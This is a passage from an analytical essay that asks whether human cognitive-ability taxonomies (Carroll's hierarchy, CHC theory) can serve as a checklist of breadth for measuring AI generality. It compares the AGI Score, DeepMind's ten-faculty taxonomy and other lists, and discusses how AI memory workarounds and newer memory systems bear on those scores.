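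Only the second statement fits the task reading well. If every pupil in a school had a pitch threshold of exactly 5 hertz, the questions would still get harder for each pupil as the tones got closer. Yet Carroll's first test would fail because the pupils wouldn't differ in ability. Someone drawing up a checklist for machines would still want to include this ability, since a machine could lack it. To do so, they would have to keep Carroll's definition and drop his condition for an ability's existence. This amendment is reasonable and perhaps small, because Carroll was stating how to demonstrate an ability and didn't claim that it would disappear if everyone became equally good.

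Differences between people also affect which tasks go into the class. For a vocabulary test that 143 university students had taken, Carroll kept 28 of the 35 questions. Test makers usually leave out questions that everyone or no one answers correctly, and Carroll also excluded any whose results correlated too weakly with the total score. This is sensible if the aim is to estimate a curve for these students, but it means that a question could leave the class because of how the students differed on it, even though the question itself stayed the same.

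A further difficulty is Carroll's claim that "whatever makes for task difficulty is what gives rise to differences in ability", which need not be true. Suppose that half the words in a vocabulary test are in very faint print, which lowers every student's score by the same amount. The faint print makes those questions harder, but the students' scores differ only because of the words they know. By Carroll's rule, faint print would be part of the definition of the ability that the test measures. A psychologist would exclude it because it affects all the students equally. Someone who uses the categories purely to sort tasks would need another reason to exclude it, or would have to accept reading faint print as one of the test's demands.

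### Processes and strategies

Carroll thought that mental processes still needed to be studied even if abilities were defined by tasks. On the page where he gives the definition, he adds that knowing the attributes of tasks can lead to inferences about the psychological processes that underlie an ability. He thought much of cognitive psychology was already a search for what makes tasks easy or hard.

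One of Carroll's examples is research by James Pellegrino and Robert Kail on tests in which people compare shapes at different angles. People take longer or make more errors when the angle between the shapes is larger and when the shapes are less familiar. From the effects of these two task attributes, and from studies of children, Pellegrino and Kail inferred that people differ at first in how they take in and compare the shapes, and later also in how fast they mentally rotate them.

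Carroll's earlier work had centred on mental processes. In *Psychometric Tests as Cognitive Tasks*, Carroll (1974) looked for the basis of a theory of abilities in two models of human thinking, one of them the AI pioneer Allen Newell's "production system". He hypothesised that a common factor arises when two or more tasks share features in which people differ, such as the kind of memory store involved, the sequence of mental operations, the strategies people use, and the type of response. On this account, the features that tasks share include the mental processes people use to solve them.

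In the same report, Carroll argued that cognitive tasks are too complex for a rigid taxonomy and that there are probably no "pure" factors. He was criticizing Guilford's scheme, which sorted abilities by the kind of content, mental operation and product involved. Carroll's own hierarchy was looser, since a task could depend on several factors at once. His argument counts against reading a taxonomy as a list of separate mental parts, and equally against reading it as a checklist in which every task has one proper place.

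Strategy raises a harder problem than process does for defining an ability by its tasks. Symmetry in a drawing of a pile of blocks doesn't help a pupil who counts the blocks one by one, but it changes the task for a pupil who looks for walls to multiply. The features that make the same drawing easy or hard therefore depend on what the pupil does with it. If an ability is defined by those features, a researcher can't always complete the definition without knowing something about the solver.

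Carroll listed differences in strategy among the complications of his model, along with tasks that call on more than one ability and knowledge that people happen to have picked up. He wanted to postpone all three until the model had succeeded in simple cases. That was reasonable for human pupils, who mostly share a few strategies. A defender of the AGI Score can't postpone the question of strategy for long, because a machine may use a strategy that no pupil has.

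Carroll hypothesised that each ability has a characteristic slope, steep for sensitivity to something physical such as pitch and shallow for a body of knowledge. In the 143 students' vocabulary test, the estimated slope was .66. With no allowance for guessing, this means a student would know about a quarter of the words one unit harder than their threshold and miss about a quarter of those one unit easier. The threshold summarises how far a student gets, but it doesn't show which words they know. One student may know more sailing terms and another more legal terms because of what they have read.

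### Factors as causes

In *Human Cognitive Abilities*, Carroll wanted to explain abilities as well as list them. In *A Theory of Cognitive Abilities*, the chapter that presents his three-level hierarchy, he wrote that an adequate theory should state the nature and place of each ability, and ideally also offer hypotheses about why people differ. In *Issues*, his introduction to the same part of the book, he said he would discuss how the theory relates to views of cognitive processes current at the time. He thought that factors were more than products of the mathematics and probably reflected physiological differences, such as the rate at which nerves fire.

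Carroll's clearest statement came in 1996, when he said that factors "represent latent causal elements in test scores" (quoted in Beaujean, 2015, *John Carroll's Views on Intelligence*). He was speaking of orthogonal factors, which are uncorrelated. He imagined a test with loadings of .6 on the general factor, .5 on fluid intelligence, .4 on a verbal factor and .3 on induction, and said one could assume that each factor influences the score independently. Because the factors are uncorrelated, the share of variation in scores that they explain together is the sum of their squared loadings. Here that is .36 + .25 + .16 + .09, or 86%. The remaining 14% would come from chance and whatever is peculiar to the test.

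A year later, in a passage that Beaujean also quotes, Carroll set a similar requirement for the general factor. He wanted evidence that it is a "true ability" in its own right, rather than merely a reflection of associations among narrower abilities, which might arise because people learn the same things together. He would hardly have needed this distinction if he had regarded factors only as convenient groupings of tasks.

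Given these passages, we can't call Carroll a supporter of the whole task reading, but they are weaker evidence for the mechanism reading than they may appear. A cause of differences in test scores could be a single component that works better in some people than in others, or a mixture of schooling, health and nerve speed that affects many components at once. As Borsboom and his colleagues argued, a cause of differences across a population need not be a part of any one person's thinking. Carroll says in these passages that factors influence scores, but not that a person's mind contains a separate unit for each factor.

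Carroll's later remarks also don't show that he had abandoned his 1987 definition. He gave a process account of abilities in 1974 and used causal language in 1996, so he seems to have held that researchers identify an ability by its tasks and then look for what in people explains it. Many sciences work in this order. Doctors, for example, defined fever by body temperature long before they knew about infections, without concluding that fever had no cause.

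### What a defender can borrow

In *The Study of Cognitive Abilities*, the first chapter of his 1993 book, Carroll observes that people sometimes speak of the ability of an object, such as a bullet that can penetrate a wooden board three inches thick. He adds that the word more often describes human individuals, and that it expresses a kind of potential. The thickness of the board sets the difficulty of the bullet's task, as the pitch difference does in the hearing test. Two bullets with quite different designs can both get through three inches of wood, so reporting that they do makes no claim about how they are built. By the same reasoning, a researcher could give an electronic guitar tuner a pitch threshold in hertz, although the tuner has no ear. This extends Carroll's idea to machines, since his own subject was people.

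The extension works best for narrow abilities. Carroll claimed that his formulation, or something close to it, applied to any cognitive ability, but conceded that researchers had tried it only to a limited extent. As it stood, it did not fit some factors, such as perceptual speed, which concerns how fast people make simple comparisons that nearly everyone gets right. For such factors, he proposed replacing difficulty with pace, so that the curve would show a person's chance of responding within a given time. In the 1993 theory he distinguished abilities of level, where tasks differ in difficulty, from abilities of speed, and suggested that this might be the broadest possible taxonomy of cognitive tasks.

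The broad categories, which the AGI Score adds up, present a more serious problem. Carroll estimated in 1987 that about half of what a typical test shares with other tests comes from a narrow factor, and the rest from broader ones. A task can therefore have at least two sources of difficulty. Smaller pitch differences explain why one hearing question is harder than another, but they can't explain what a hard question about pitch has in common with a hard question about rhythm, and the category "auditory processing" covers both.

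To study the general factor, Carroll proposed choosing tasks from several unrelated narrow factors that all load on it, and looking for attributes that make tasks of every kind harder. He knew of no one who had tried this and wasn't sure it could be done. The same method might work one level down, for broad abilities such as fluid reasoning or visual processing. Until someone finds such an attribute for a broad ability, we have only part of the definition Carroll wanted. We have a list of narrower abilities, some with a known source of difficulty, grouped together because people's scores on them correlate.

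Carroll therefore supports the idea that an ability is defined by a class of tasks and by what makes them hard. He does not claim that the categories imply nothing about the solver. Anyone who makes that further claim has to argue for it separately, and could start with the demands of particular tasks, where Carroll's method is strongest.

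## The case for using the categories as a checklist of breadth

A defender of the AGI Score can concede most of what the critics say. Perhaps factors describe only how people differ, and perhaps GPT-5 has nothing like human fluid reasoning. GPT-5 still couldn't answer a question about the previous day's conversation. People solve problems of this kind every day, and anyone can observe that GPT-5 didn't, without knowing how it works. The defence turns cases like this into a general argument:

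1. A system is general to the extent that it succeeds at many kinds of problem.
2. Each category in an ability taxonomy picks out a kind of problem by what it demands of a solver.
3. A system's results on a sample of problems from a category show whether it can solve problems of that kind.
4. Therefore, a system that fails throughout a category lacks breadth, whatever its design.

No single author has set out the whole argument, but parts of it have supporters. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI partly by versatility, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* equates generality with the ability to operate across a wide array of cognitive functions. The argument also rests on the premise that the categories sort problems. The psychologist Ian Deary came close to saying this when he called the three-level hierarchy of abilities "a taxonomy of tests, not of humans' mental structures", a remark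 Borsboom and Dolan (2006) quote in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*. Deary was describing human tests, so applying his remark to machines is a further step.

Borsboom's argument about differences between people leaves most of this case intact, because none of its premises is about a process inside the solver. The argument does challenge the premise that the categories sort problems, since psychologists used people's scores to decide which problems belong together, and other solvers might produce other groupings. In an experiment described in *The Structure of Individual Differences*, 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children attempted the same 15 tasks about the physical or social world. Both species had a similar factor for spatial problems, but the chimpanzees had one other factor and the children had two, so the number of categories depended on who attempted the tasks. A defender can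 answer that the checklist can still use the finer grouping. If chimpanzees fail at some kind of social problem, a heading for such problems will show it, even if their own scores would never have suggested that heading.

Success on a sample of problems may not show that a model can solve the whole kind. Sühr and colleagues argue that the model may have answered correctly because its training data contained similar questions, and Kearns doubts whether machines that solve one task under a heading tend to solve the others.

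Critics rarely deny that generality involves success at many kinds of problem, but it may involve more. In the OECD chapter *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo warns that success at a task is a poor guide to what else a system can do. Computers became superhuman at chess in the late 1990s and needed about 20 more years to reach human level at Go. Hernández-Orallo holds that abilities allow a person or machine to develop new skills, so a system that had learned each kind of problem separately could pass many tests and still lack those abilities.

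This argument only shows what follows when a system fails. Hendrycks and colleagues also draw a conclusion from success, since they count a score of 100% as AGI. That conclusion requires the further premise that the list includes every kind of problem that matters.

### What a system accomplishes and how

The clearest recent statement of the defence is Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a taxonomy of ten "cognitive faculties" that covers what a system can accomplish and leaves open how it does so, citing the vision researcher David Marr for this distinction.

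Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, argued that scientists need to describe the nervous system at four nearly independent levels. *Computational, algorithmic, and implementation level analyses of information processing systems*, a summary of his 1982 book *Vision*, gives the three levels of the later version:

- The computational level concerns the problem that the system solves, and why that is the appropriate thing to compute.
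- The algorithmic level concerns the steps that the system goes through and how it represents the information.
- The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps.

Suppose a librarian and a computer each have to put 100 names in alphabetical order. At the computational level they face the same problem, and anyone can check the result. The librarian picks up one card at a time and moves it back through the sorted pile until it is in place. The computer divides the list into small pieces, sorts them, and merges them into larger ones. Either method would work with cards or computer chips, so the algorithm is also partly independent of the hardware. Marr thought that the problem generally determines the computation, while the mechanisms depend on the hardware available. If ability categories belong at the computational level, researchers can apply them to both brains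 and language models.

Marr's computational level specifies what counts as success, but the example also shows that a task's difficulty depends partly on the algorithm. The librarian makes 99 comparisons if the names arrive in the right order and 4,950 if they arrive in reverse. The computer's method takes between 316 and 573 comparisons for any starting order. A reversed list is much harder than a sorted one for the librarian, but makes little difference to the computer. Carroll defined an ability by what makes tasks hard, so his definition can't be applied at the computational level alone. A checklist that records only success and failure doesn't require an account of difficulty, but it gives less information about how much of an ability a success demonstrates.

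Burnell and colleagues follow their own principle closely for memory. Psychologists usually separate short-term from long-term memory, but these are mechanisms of the human brain that a machine may not have. The taxonomy therefore has one faculty for keeping track of information over time, where the AGI Score has three categories. Burnell and colleagues follow the principle less closely for reasoning, where they add that automatic pattern matching would not typically count. By this standard, two systems could give the same right answers to the same logic problems and only one of them might be reasoning, even though both would deserve credit if only what they accomplished mattered.

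### DeepMind's faculties and protocol

Burnell and colleagues draw on experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. They describe eight of their faculties as building blocks:

- Perception is taking in information from images, sound or text.
- Generation is producing text, speech, movements or computer commands.
- Attention is focusing on what matters and ignoring the rest.
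- Learning is acquiring new knowledge or skills.
- Memory is storing information and retrieving it later.
- Reasoning is drawing valid conclusions.
- Metacognition is knowing and monitoring one's own thinking, for example by judging how likely an answer is to be right.
- Executive functions include planning, holding back a habitual response and switching between tasks.

Two of the ten faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the other eight. Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten is likely to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They say that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance outside the tests.

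In the first stage of their protocol, evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, vary in format, and range from easy to hard for people. Evaluators should keep them private, so that no developer can train a model on them, and have a third party audit both the tasks and the results. In the second stage, a large and demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education attempts the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, evaluators calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentages rather than a single total, so it shows whether a system does at least as well as half the sample on every faculty. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the profiles with invented systems and do not score a real one.

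The human sample fills a gap in the AGI Score, which relies on pass marks and graders' judgement. But ranking a machine among people works badly when people's scores hardly differ. Suppose a task has 20 easy questions and 95% of the sample answer all of them correctly. A system that also gets all 20 right outperforms only 5% of the sample, so its rank looks poor even though it made no mistakes. Mixing easy and hard tasks reduces the problem. A machine that failed the easy tasks would lose points that nearly everyone else earned, but it might make them up on the hard ones and still rank well, so the evaluators would need to publish the results for each task.

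Many of the necessary tests did not exist when the taxonomy came out. Burnell and colleagues found useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the better benchmarks were also fully public, so models could have been trained on the questions. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the taxonomy, they added executive functions to the areas with the largest gaps and launched a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* is an account by a member of a team that won a prize for a test of executive functions, though one such test doesn't establish that the area now has good coverage.

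These gaps matter to the defence because an empty category shows missing breadth only if the system failed every task in it. The category may instead be empty because nobody had a suitable task to give.

### What human testing leaves out

The claim that the list is complete has a more basic problem, which comes from the way factor analysis works. Suppose that two tests draw on the same ability, and that each score is the person's ability plus some luck. Let V be the variance of the ability in the group (a measure of how much people differ in it), and let L be the variance due to luck in each test. If luck on one test is unrelated to ability and to luck on the other, then

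correlation between the tests = V / (V + L)

The correlation is .5 when V and L are equal, .09 when V is a tenth of L, and zero when everyone has the same amount of the ability. The formula does not include the average level of the ability, so an ability that everyone has in full produces no factor, just like one that nobody has.

In Carroll's block-counting test, for example, every pupil could count blocks in plain view, but a machine might not be able to.

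Language is a more important example. Borsboom and Dolan point out that all normal children learn to speak without effort in their first few years, and that a psychologist can observe this in a single infant. They quote the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who wrote that studying one person could reveal a great deal about learning, memory or inference, but could not have led anyone to discover the general factor. Factor analysis can detect differences in how quickly children pick up a language, but not the much larger capacity they share.

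Other methods can reveal abilities that nearly everyone has. When brain damage takes one away, for example, psychologists can see what the patient can no longer do. Burnell and colleagues separate detecting edges and colours from recognising objects partly because research on people shows that one can be impaired without the other. The AGI Score also contains tasks that almost every adult would pass, such as recognising everyday objects and saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. These additions improve the checklist, but the century of factor analysis behind CHC theory cannot provide evidence for them, because healthy adults hardly differ on them.

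Hernández-Orallo also notes that one human ability may group essentially different elements merely because they go together in our species. Kyllonen reports a related complaint about Carroll's scheme and CHC theory, which both combine retrieving knowledge with producing ideas. Similarly, the AGI Score's category for long-term memory retrieval covers both listing uses for a pencil and not inventing facts. A machine might be good at one and hopeless at the other. A score of zero in a category would still reveal a gap, but a partial score can hide a kind of problem that the machine never solves.

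The factors researchers could find depended heavily on which tests had been written. According to Kyllonen, the earliest batteries combined school tasks such as spelling with tests of pitch and memory from psychology laboratories. During the Second World War, a US Army unit set out to test every conceivable mental function, and added tests of mechanics, foresight and planning, some of them on film. Guilford later added tests of creativity to fill places in his own scheme. Emotional intelligence became a research topic only in the 1990s, too late for Carroll's survey. When psychologists then tested it alongside the usual abilities, they found factors for it. The absence of a factor may therefore mean only that nobody had written tests for it, though this doesn't make the older factors unreal.

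Evidence from people can also mislead someone who wants to shorten the list, because a correlation between two abilities in people does not show that a machine with one will have the other. Kyllonen suggests that a test of AI may not need a memory category, because working memory correlates highly with fluid intelligence in people and because technology reduces the need to memorise arbitrary strings. But leaving out memory would have hidden the clearest gap in GPT-5's profile.

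Machines also face tasks that no human test contains. Burnell and colleagues mention generating images directly and perceiving the world by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. They also list text perception separately under perception. People read by sight or touch, but a language model receives text as tokens, which are chunks of characters converted into numbers. The model doesn't have to pick out letters in an image, but tokens lose some information, and models have had trouble with spelling as a result. Burnell and colleagues would require an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who could see it. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) goes further from the human list, adding separate scales for tool use and self-revision to extend beyond CHC theory.

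How much these omissions matter depends on what generality means. Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a system has the breadth of a well-educated adult, and by that standard it doesn't need LiDAR. Omitting abilities that all adults share is a greater problem for them, because these abilities are part of human breadth by any definition and are the hardest to find with factor analysis.

### Four lists compared

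The lists researchers now use for AI differ a good deal. Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold built theirs by merging Thurstone's abilities and the CHC factors with topics from animal cognition and AI research. They matched terms that meant the same thing and tried to keep the number manageable, ending with 14 abilities. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, adapted that list for ADeLe, a set of questions rated on 18 demands. The table compares these two lists with the AGI Score and DeepMind's taxonomy. Parentheses mark a topic that a list covers mainly inside another category.

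| Kind of problem | AGI Score (10) | DeepMind (10) | Hernández-Orallo and Vold (14) | ADeLe (18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | General knowledge | (memory) | None | Applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences; everyday knowledge |
| Language | Reading and writing | (perception; generation) | Comprehension and expression; communication | Verbal comprehension; verbal expression |
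| Reasoning and mathematics | On-the-spot reasoning; mathematics | Reasoning; problem solving | Quantitative and logical reasoning | Logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning |
| Learning | (long-term memory storage) | Learning | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction |
| Memory | Working memory; long-term memory storage; long-term memory retrieval | Memory | Memory processes | None |
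| Attention | (speed) | Attention | Attention and search | Attention and scan |
| Planning and self-control | (on-the-spot reasoning) | Executive functions | Planning and acting; emotion and self-control | None |
| Monitoring one's own thinking | None | Metacognition | Metacognition and confidence assessment | Identifying relevant information; critical thinking; calibrating knowns and unknowns |
| Other people | (on-the-spot reasoning) | Social cognition | Mind modelling and social interaction | Mind modelling and social cognition |
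| Sight and hearing | Visual processing; auditory processing | Perception | Visual processing; auditory processing | None |
| Space and action | (visual processing) | Generation | Sensorimotor interaction; navigation | Spatio-physical reasoning |
| Speed | Speed | None | None | None |
| Other features of the task | None | None | None | Atypicality; volume |

Some of the omissions follow from what each list is for. ADeLe covers only text, so Zhou and colleagues dropped hearing. They also regard working memory as offering little insight into AI systems. They added knowledge, which the 14-ability list lacks because its makers treat knowledge as something abilities help a system acquire. ADeLe's last two dimensions are atypicality, which is how unusual a question is, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it. Neither is an ability in the ordinary sense.

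The AGI Score has no category for metacognition, and it tests planning and the understanding of other minds only as parts of on-the-spot reasoning. A system that failed every social task could therefore still earn points in that category, while under DeepMind's taxonomy it would show a weakness in a separate faculty. A model that keeps nothing between sessions scores zero in one of the AGI Score's categories, but under DeepMind's taxonomy its knowledge of facts would still count towards memory, and in ADeLe the failure would not appear at all. A zero in a category does indicate a kind of problem the system cannot solve, but whether a given failure produces a zero depends on how finely the categories are divided.

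Speed is a category only in the AGI Score. Kyllonen doubts that human speed tests would add much for machines, because a typical one is just an easy vocabulary or reasoning test with a time limit. Burnell and colleagues accept that speed is partly cognitive, since it depends on the strategies a system uses, but they leave it out because it also depends on hardware and the network. This reason fits poorly with their principle that only the accomplishment matters, because a self-driving car that notices a hazard too late has failed whether the cause is a bad strategy or a slow chip. Their proposal in the same passage to measure response speed across all the faculties is better, and would make speed a condition on every kind of problem instead of a separate kind.

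### Rules for extending the list

A defender can reply that a checklist is easy to extend with any missing heading, such as one for social problems or for counting visible objects. This is a good reply to any particular omission, but the number of possible headings is unlimited, so the defender also needs a rule for choosing them.

Factor analysis of machines' scores cannot currently supply a rule for dividing the checklist into categories. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. A checklist based on that result would have only one category.

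Hernández-Orallo and Vold used a different test, which separates two abilities if a system, natural or artificial, could conceivably master one and fail at the other. This test doesn't depend on differences between people, so it can recognise an ability that all people share. But it allows far too many distinctions. One can conceive of a machine that adds even numbers but fails with odd ones, and nobody wants separate headings for those. Hernández-Orallo gives a second version, in which abilities are different if they could conceivably rely on different mechanisms, as deduction and induction might. A defender who wants the categories to be independent of mechanisms can't use that version.

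Zhou and colleagues come closer to a rule based only on tasks. They regard two dimensions as redundant if nobody can construct a question that demands a lot of one and little of the other. Asking where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away demands a lot of understanding of other minds and no arithmetic, so those two dimensions aren't redundant. This rule can remove duplicates from a list, but it can't show which demands are missing.

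*The Arrangement of Abilities*, an earlier book chapter by Hernández-Orallo (2017), proposed arranging tasks by how similar their solutions are. The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures how much information one object contains about another by the length of the shortest program that turns one into the other. A program for multiplying by 7 needs only a tiny change to multiply by 8, so these tasks would be close together, while recognising a face would be far from both. The calculation does not depend on any population of people or machines. But no general procedure can compute these shortest programs exactly, and a task may have several quite different solutions. Even with good estimates, somebody would have to decide how far apart two tasks must be to belong in separate categories.

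A more practical starting point is what people need to do. In O*NET, an occupational database that Kyllonen describes, analysts rate the importance and required level of 52 abilities in more than 950 occupations. They rate what the job requires, so an ability can rate highly even if every worker has it. The list includes speech recognition and selective attention. However, O*NET covers only paid work and has no ratings for emotional intelligence or collaboration. Because the analysts rate a fixed list, they also can't discover an ability that its makers overlooked.

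The defence may work best with a rule that adds categories in response to failures. If a system does well in every category but still can't do something that most people can, that failure is a candidate for a new category, unless an existing one explains it. The failure in Lin's example, where models reversed many of their moral preferences when a researcher relabelled the options, would qualify. Consistency could become its own category or, like speed, a condition on all the others. The list therefore stays open, and a system that does well in every category has shown breadth only over the kinds of problem that somebody has thought to include.

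## The rival view that the categories name parts of a mind

A checklist of tasks gives the same credit to a model that remembers yesterday's conversation as to one that reads a saved transcript of it just before answering. Hendrycks and colleagues would say that only the model that remembers has long-term memory. They did not want to rely solely on tasks that a system could solve through "compensatory strategies", so they set out to test whether AI systems have the underlying narrow abilities that people have. This is close to the mechanism reading, and it lets them say that a system did a task but lacks the ability, which a list of task results cannot show.

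They are stricter about this in some categories than in others. Generating images earns points for visual processing, although they note that a model computes a picture directly, while a person often needs a tool to show a complicated mental image. They accept the picture as a "measurable proxy" for imagination. For memory, a good result isn't enough if the system got it in the wrong way.

### The engine and its weakest parts

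Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to a high-performance engine. Overall intelligence is its horsepower, an idea they take from Jensen, and the broad abilities are its components. The weakest components limit what the engine can do, and they describe several critical parts of the AI engine in 2025 as "highly defective". In their example, a system with an AGI Score of 90% but 0% for long-term memory storage would be severely limited by a kind of amnesia.

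The engine analogy implies that a zero in one category will cause trouble in other kinds of work. An assistant that forgets its client every night will do badly at a month-long audit, even if it makes no mistakes in arithmetic. A defender of the task reading can agree, because the audit requires memory as well as arithmetic. The analogy adds the claim that one defective part causes failures in many jobs, so repairing it would help with all of them.

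But the analogy fits AI systems imperfectly. Good pistons can't do the work of a broken fuel pump, whereas AI systems often use a strong ability in place of a weak one, as Hendrycks and colleagues report. If such substitutes always worked, the weakest ability wouldn't limit the system, so anyone who relies on the analogy has to show that they eventually fail.

### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues call these substitutions "capability contortions" and give two examples. One is using a long context window in place of long-term memory. A developer fills the window with everything the model may need, such as earlier conversations or a program's entire code. The model can then answer questions about the material, but only because the text is in the window. In a new session, someone has to supply the text again.

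This gets expensive. Suppose that a user's conversations add 10,000 tokens a day, and that the model reads the whole history once a day. Over 30 days it reads

10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 4.65 million tokens

to keep up with 300,000 tokens of new text, so it reads each token 15.5 times on average. Over a year the average rises to 183 times. Developers can save some of the intermediate results, which lowers the cost, but the history still has to fit in the window. Hendrycks and colleagues add that so much text can overload the model's attention, and that the method fails for tasks that build up context over days or weeks.

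The other example is the use of search in place of reliable recall. Models learn many facts in training but often state false ones just as confidently. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 did so on more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions answered without the internet. Giving the model a search tool reduces such errors, but Hendrycks and colleagues think this hides two separate weaknesses. The model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no store of its own experiences that it can update. Web search can't make up for the missing store, because what a user told the model last week isn't on the web.

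The word "contortion" implies that there is a proper way to do the task. Suppose that two systems read a short story on Monday and answer 20 questions about it correctly on Wednesday. One adjusted its weights on Monday, and the other kept a copy of the story and reread it on Wednesday. Both did the task, which was to answer the questions, and nothing in that description makes rereading a workaround. Similarly, a pupil can multiply to answer a block-counting question, and Carroll set aside that difference in strategy. Someone who knows only the results can't tell which system reread the story.

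### The same diagnoses as task demands

A defender of the task reading can reply by making the task harder until the workaround fails. Hendrycks and colleagues partly do this. Their tests of long-term storage take place in a new session, with external tools such as internet search switched off. In one test, the system reads a 3,000-word story and, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, answers questions about the plot and the characters' motives. In another, it sees 10 to 20 words and later has to name at least 90% of them, with at least 90% of its answers correct. In a third, a user mentions a new body weight, and after a week's worth of experiences the system has to use that figure in a calculation without a reminder.

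Burnell and colleagues suggest measuring how much a system can remember, for how long, and how accurately, which would make such demands more exact. Adding a limit on cost and a rule about tools would cover most of Hendrycks and colleagues' complaints.

| What is missing, on the mechanism reading | The same complaint as a task demand | What the demand leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A store for new experiences | Use a correction that the user made a week ago, at no more than a fixed cost and without outside tools | Whether the system stored the correction or reread the conversation |
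| Reliable access to what the model learned in training | Answer specific factual questions with search switched off, and invent answers to fewer than 5% | Whether the model never learned a fact or learned it and couldn't retrieve it |

The restated demands keep nearly everything that matters in practice. A system that has to reread a year of conversations will exceed the cost limit, and one that gets lost in the text will give wrong answers. Evaluators can check both without seeing inside the system. They can also add tasks to investigate some of what the table leaves open. If a model gives the right date for one wording of a question and a wrong date for another, it probably learned the date but has trouble retrieving it.

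The restatement can't preserve the idea that a system might meet every demand and still lack the ability. Suppose that computation became so cheap that a model could reread a lifetime of conversations for a fraction of a cent, and that it never lost track of them. On the task reading, this model could keep information for a lifetime, but on the mechanism reading it would still have no long-term memory. The task reading seems better for judging how general the system is, because the missing component no longer affects what anyone can do with the system. Until computation is that cheap, the result depends on where evaluators set the cost limit, and a system could fail one year and pass the next merely because computation had become cheaper.

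The phrase "without outside tools" is a bigger problem for the task reading. In a test of human memory, a notebook is an outside tool because it is not part of the person. A language model, however, may come with a database that its developer built into the product. Whether that database is a tool or part of the system depends on how one describes the engineering, which a description of the task doesn't cover.

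### Tools and whole systems

Burnell and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by evaluating the whole system, including any built-in tools or modules. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work internally, and it may not be possible to separate the model from the rest. Results for the model alone would also be a poor guide to the product's performance. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain has modules too, so machines are not unique in relying on several components.

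Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that this has drawbacks. The same model may appear more intelligent when a developer builds better software around it, which is like concluding that a person became more intelligent because they were given a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of memory for historical events, the test measures how well it searches. Burnell and colleagues leave such cases to the designers of each test, but insist that designers at least give human participants the same tools they expect the AI systems to use.

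Giving the person and the machine the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but a test that allows search still doesn't measure memory. If both can look up the date of a battle, their results show who is better at looking up dates. Anyone testing memory has to take search away from both, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

The two approaches can lead to different scores for the same product. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that ChatGPT would draw on all of a user's past conversations. Six months later, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-5, could sometimes answer a question about the previous day, but the zero still makes sense if the memory feature counts as an outside tool. An evaluator who followed Burnell and colleagues would have included the feature and probably given some credit for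 it.

### What AI systems remember in 2026

ChatGPT's memory has improved since then. When OpenAI introduced the feature in 2024, it saved mainly what users asked it to remember, and the notes went out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post from June 2026, describes a replacement in which a background process condenses many past chats into an up-to-date record and supplies relevant parts as context when the user starts a new conversation. After a trip in July, for instance, a note that the user is going to Singapore becomes a note that the user went there. Users can read and correct a summary of what the system has recorded.

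This differs from both methods in the story example. The model doesn't reread every old conversation, and OpenAI doesn't describe any change to the model's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues might still call it a contortion, since the information reaches the model through its context window. But the method avoids most of the computation that rereading requires, which was one of their main reasons for doubting such substitutes could last.

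OpenAI tested whether the system carries facts forward, follows the user's preferences, and takes account of the passage of time. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the scores:

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

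These are large improvements, although the 2026 version still failed more than a quarter of the preference tests. The tests also differ from those in the AGI Score. A condensed record of past chats should work well for recalling a user's job or diet, but it seems less suited to repeating a limerick word for word after two days or redrawing a circuit diagram, which the AGI Score also requires. Without results on those tasks, no one can say how many of the 10 points ChatGPT would now earn, but zero would poorly describe what it does.

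Other systems keep notes in files. Anthropic had two of its Claude models play Slay the Spire, a card game that takes many attempts to master. Access to persistent files improved the performance of Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, three times as much as it improved that of the earlier Opus 4.8. Both models could keep notes, so the difference presumably came from how well they used them. The files alone don't determine how much a model benefits from past experience, which is a reason to test the model and its memory together.

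Storing more information doesn't always help. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, describes an experiment in which facts changed after an agent had recorded them. An agent that only added new notes to the old ones scored .21, while one with no memory scored .31. Bronsdon also cites *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 papers, which found that researchers had concentrated more on collecting and retrieving information than on managing or discarding it. Burnell and colleagues include forgetting outdated information among the abilities that make up memory. The restated demand should include it as well, because a system can recall outdated information perfectly and still make mistakes by acting on it.

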